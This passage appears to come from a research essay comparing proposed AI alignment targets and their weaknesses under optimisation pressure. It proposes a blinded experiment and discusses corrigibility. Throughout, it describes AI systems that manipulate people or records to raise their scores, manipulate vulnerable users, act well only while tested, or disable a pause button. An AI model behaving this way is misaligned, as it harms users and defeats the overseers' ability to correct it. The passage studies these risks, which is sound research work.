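| Reward can express the goal | Open | Shown | Shown | Shown |
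| Changing people or records doesn't pay | Open | Argued | Open | Open |
| True objective keeps rising | Open | Open | Argued | Argued |
| Computable at scale | Open | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Correctable | Argued | Argued | Open | Open |

A concrete specification would have to show whom it includes. Konya and colleagues give reasons for including everyone in the Will matrix if a system affects everyone. Their later Chain of Alignment experiment aimed to represent the American public, but its participants were much keener on AI than the country as a whole. Effective empowerment counts only the person the assistant serves, so bystanders can lose power. Heitzig and Potham count everyone in the robot's model equally, but expect disputes about who counts as human when the model covers very large populations.

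A concrete specification would have to show that its measure tracks the concept it is meant to capture. The Will matrix is carefully defined but has had only toy tests. The Chain of Alignment score matched expert ratings, but those ratings were predictions of what would help, and the experiment didn't follow any users to see whether they fared better. The experts expected some rules to do little. Their estimates of how much each rule would serve the objectives ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1.

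An assistant that aimed to increase effective empowerment gave simulated cooks useful help, but an assistant can also increase it by withholding good advice. Heitzig and Potham support their measure with axioms and mostly sensible predictions. But an assistant following their measure can offer a menu so long that people pick the wrong item almost half the time, and nobody has compared the measure's scores with people's own sense of their power.

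A concrete specification would have to show that the data are enough to measure its target. People could fill only a tiny part of the Will matrix, and predicted votes for the rest can misrepresent whole groups. For Chain of Alignment, about 300 people voted on the final objectives and experts assessed every rule, so the data determine the score for those participants. Effective empowerment depends only on what people do and what happens next, which a system can record, and similar estimates came close to exact values in small puzzles.

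Heitzig and Potham's objective needs much more than a record of what a person has done, because two models could both match that record and still differ on what she could achieve if she had other goals.

Heitzig and Potham handle aggregation best, because they prove which formulas satisfy their conditions. They also acknowledge that one person's power over two unrelated parts of life is the sum of the power in each, but that they couldn't keep this property for a group. Chain of Alignment has a clear rule, which requires a minimum level of support overall and in every group, but Konya and colleagues leave conflicting wishes to future work. The Will matrix has no fixed rule, and effective empowerment has no way to aggregate across people.

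**The form of the reward.** The Chain of Alignment score gives each answer one number, which is usually higher for good answers than for bad ones. The formula assumes that each rule's effect doesn't depend on the other rules. This could fail if following either of two rules makes an answer helpful but following both makes it patronising.

Myers and colleagues have used effective empowerment as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Heitzig and Potham's objective also works step by step if their parameter for caution about uncertainty equals 1, but it doesn't forbid taking power away temporarily. Nobody can check the form of the Will matrix's reward until someone chooses an aggregation rule.

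A specification would have to show how it prevents a system from improving its score by changing people or records. Chain of Alignment has the best defence, since the public votes on the objectives before the chatbot answers anyone. Flattering a user can't change those objectives, though it might still earn a better rating from GPT-4o. A system that follows the Will matrix keeps measuring the wishes of people it has already influenced. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment might gain by restricting its own observations. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might mislead people about each other, and warn that someone could manipulate the list of goals, for example by splitting one goal into many.

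Nobody has shown that any of the four measures stays reliable under optimisation pressure. Myers and colleagues prove that more effective empowerment raises a lower bound on people's average reward, but the reward itself can still fall. Heitzig and Potham rely on soft maximisation, which helps against small errors but does little against large ones. The Chain of Alignment experiment didn't train a chatbot on its score.

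**Scale.** *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant new evidence. It describes agents trained to seek empowerment in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent sees only part of the world and each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. Early in training, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. This makes it more plausible that a system could estimate empowerment in a complicated world, but these agents were increasing their own empowerment, which is much easier than increasing a person's.

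The experiment also shows how much an agent's measured empowerment depends on what the designers choose to count. Ji and colleagues counted only what an agent carried. If they had included its health and hunger, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill.

Heitzig and Potham's objective can be calculated exactly only in small worlds, and they plan a second paper on larger ones. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* does describe a learning method. Its first phase, which learns how people behave, should converge reliably. Heitzig and Potham are less certain about the phase that learns the robot's policy, because the robot's behaviour and people's power keep affecting each other. A grader could apply the Chain of Alignment rules to millions of answers, but every new subject would need more voters and experts. The Will matrix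 is far too large to fill in or calculate.

A concrete specification would have to show that people could correct mistakes. The Will matrix policy takes a new reading before each action, and people can read and rewrite the Chain of Alignment rules. Both features give good reason to expect that people could make corrections, but neither has been tested with a powerful system. Effective empowerment includes nothing that protects people's ability to change it. Heitzig and Potham's robot usually leaves its pause button enabled, but it may disable the button if it overestimates its own usefulness.

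Chain of Alignment looks strong in the table partly because its scope is the narrowest. Its score covers single answers on one subject in one country, while the Will matrix is supposed to cover every future that anyone cares about.

### An experiment with rising pressure

The lack of evidence about optimisation pressure is the most important gap researchers could start to fill now. A team could train a chatbot on the Chain of Alignment score at six strengths, from no training to far more than any developer would normally use. It should train several copies at each strength, since a single run might be a fluke, and then ask them all the same new questions.

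An independent panel would rate each answer from −1 to 1 on how well it served the public's objectives. The panel would include people drawn by lot and experts who had no part in writing the rules. Its members would not know which chatbot wrote which answer, and the team would never use their ratings to train or select a chatbot.

The chatbot's answers could persuade panel members even if they never interact with it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Panel members should therefore get independently checked facts about each question before they rate the answers. If possible, the team should also follow real users of the milder versions for several months and record whether they achieved what they wanted.

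Before training starts, the team should publish what counts as failure. For example, the measure fails if its score keeps rising while the panel's average falls below its peak by an amount that chance alone would rarely produce. The highest of six averages is partly luck, so the team should use one set of questions to find the peak and another to measure the drop.

If panel ratings have a typical spread of 0.5, about 400 answers at each strength would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.1. The team would need the same number of additional answers to find the peak. With three ratings per answer, the panel would give 14,400 ratings in total. At five minutes each, these would take 1,200 hours, which is affordable for an AI company.

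Suppose the measure rises from 0.30 to 0.75 over the six strengths, while the panel's average rises from 0.30 to 0.48 and then falls to 0.34. The measure has failed, even though the most heavily trained chatbot is still slightly better than the untrained one. A developer could use the score up to the peak, but would have no grounds for saying that training beyond it serves the public better.

Averages can also hide rare dangerous answers. If none of 400 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who were vulnerable, and a sample of 400 conversations would include about eight with such users. The team should include many more conversations with vulnerable users and pay other people to search for harmful answers. It should also set a separate limit for harmful answers,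 such as no more than one answer in a thousand that encourages self-harm.

A similar experiment could test a measure of agency. Assistants trained at different strengths would help people with their work for a month and then be switched off for a week. The panel would look at what people did with the assistant and what they could still do without it. If measured agency rose while people became unable to write a letter alone, the panel would have to decide whether that was a loss.

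The experiment could not establish much about systems more capable than the panel. A rising panel score might mean that the answers are getting better, or that the panel can no longer find what is wrong with them. A capable system might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The team could partly check for the first problem by having lay people and experts rate the same answers separately. If lay ratings keep rising after expert ratings have started to fall, the team learns roughly how much training it takes to fool lay people, but not how much it would take to fool experts.

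A chatbot that answers questions also has far fewer ways to do harm than a system that runs a hospital. Passing the test with a chatbot would justify trying the measure on a system with slightly more power and repeating the test, but it wouldn't justify relying on the measure in a system that runs a hospital.

### Using a measure without maximising it

A measure that fails under strong optimization pressure can still be useful under weaker pressure. A system could pursue some other goal, such as helping its user, and treat the measure as a limit. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing an action only if it leaves the long-term outlook for human power at least as good as if everyone's present power stayed the same. The system would then no longer have a reason to keep increasing people's power whether or not they want it.

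Under this limit, later gains can still make up for earlier losses, so the robot could take away all of a woman's power for ten steps if it gave her enough extra power afterwards. A designer could also require a minimum level of power for every person at every moment. But Heitzig and Potham note that strict limits may leave the robot with no permitted action, as when a river is about to flood one of two villages whatever the robot does.

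Konya and colleagues propose a similar use for the Chain of Alignment score: blocking any answer or action that scores below a threshold. Such a limit can still fail when the system is optimising for something else. If a shopping assistant earns commission and has to score at least 0.5, it will search for profitable answers that the measure overrates just enough to let through. The incentive to exploit the measure's errors remains, though it is weaker than under direct maximisation because the assistant gains nothing by scoring 0.9 instead of 0.5.

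The measure could also serve as an audit. Konya and colleagues suggest using their score in regulation or in safety checks before a company releases a model. Keeping the measure out of training means that models are optimized for it much less, since choosing the best of 20 finished models is a far weaker search than training one on the score for weeks. But a company that fails the audit will change its model and try again, and over the years the audit becomes a target too. Jacobs and Wallach describe how this happened with statistical scores for teachers. Once the scores affected their jobs, teachers taught to the test and schools manipulated their results. Auditors can slow this down by changing the questions and keeping some of them secret.

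A third use of such a measure is as evidence for the people who write documents like Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. If a survey shows that most people object to how a model handles a subject, the writers can look into the reasons and change the text. The measure then affects the system only through human judgement, and outsiders can argue with the result. An early version of Anthropic's constitution drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so a good measure of public will might well be an improvement on such sources.

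The drawback is that the authors decide which evidence to act on. The company must also use the document in training, usually by having a model score answers against it. Strong training can then exploit the scoring model's mistakes, even if everything in the document is sound.

### Following instructions and accepting correction

Some researchers would use neither target, at least for the first very capable systems. They would build a system that follows people's instructions and lets them stop it, retrain it or change its goals. Researchers call willingness to accept such correction corrigibility. *How to specify an alignment target* contrasts targets that people set once with targets that they can keep changing, and it puts instruction-following in the second group. Coherent extrapolated volition is closer to the first, since people would start the process once and the AI would then run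 it.

The case for corrigibility is strong. A corrigible system can be useful before anyone defines the will of humanity or counts anyone's goals. If an instruction turns out badly, people can give a different one. Wiener warned against giving the wrong purpose to a machine that people can't stop in time, and a corrigible system is meant to let people stop it in time. Every specification in the table also has serious gaps, so a designer should expect to be wrong and put a high value on being able to fix mistakes.

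But instructions have gaps too. A council that tells a system to cut hospital waiting times doesn't add that it shouldn't do this by frightening patients away. *How to specify an alignment target* suggests that a system may be able to do what people mean only by referring to their broader values, which would bring back the problem of finding those values. Accepting correction also helps only if people can see that something is wrong. Once a system changes the world in ways they can't follow, they will need AI systems to explain what is happening, and those systems could mislead them. If the training methods that made a system obedient stop working as it becomes more capable, the goals it has at that point may become permanent.

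The proposal also leaves open whose instructions the system follows. Suppose a mayor loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders the system to cut off electricity to districts that voted against her. The new mayor orders it not to. Both can argue that a safe system accepts correction, so the system needs a rule about who has authority. Whoever writes that rule gains much of the power that Konya and colleagues wanted to give to humanity as a whole.

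Supporters can fairly reply that, in a town with a working court, elections, courts and laws handle this old political problem better than any Will matrix could. But those institutions restrain rulers partly because rulers depend on officials, police officers and engineers who can refuse an order, and a machine that obeys whoever controls it removes that restraint.

A designer could combine the two approaches and have the system refuse any instruction that takes away too much of other people's power. This would stop the defeated mayor. But it would also let the system overrule people whenever it calculates that an instruction takes away too much power, even if its measure of power is wrong and the instruction would have corrected that measure.
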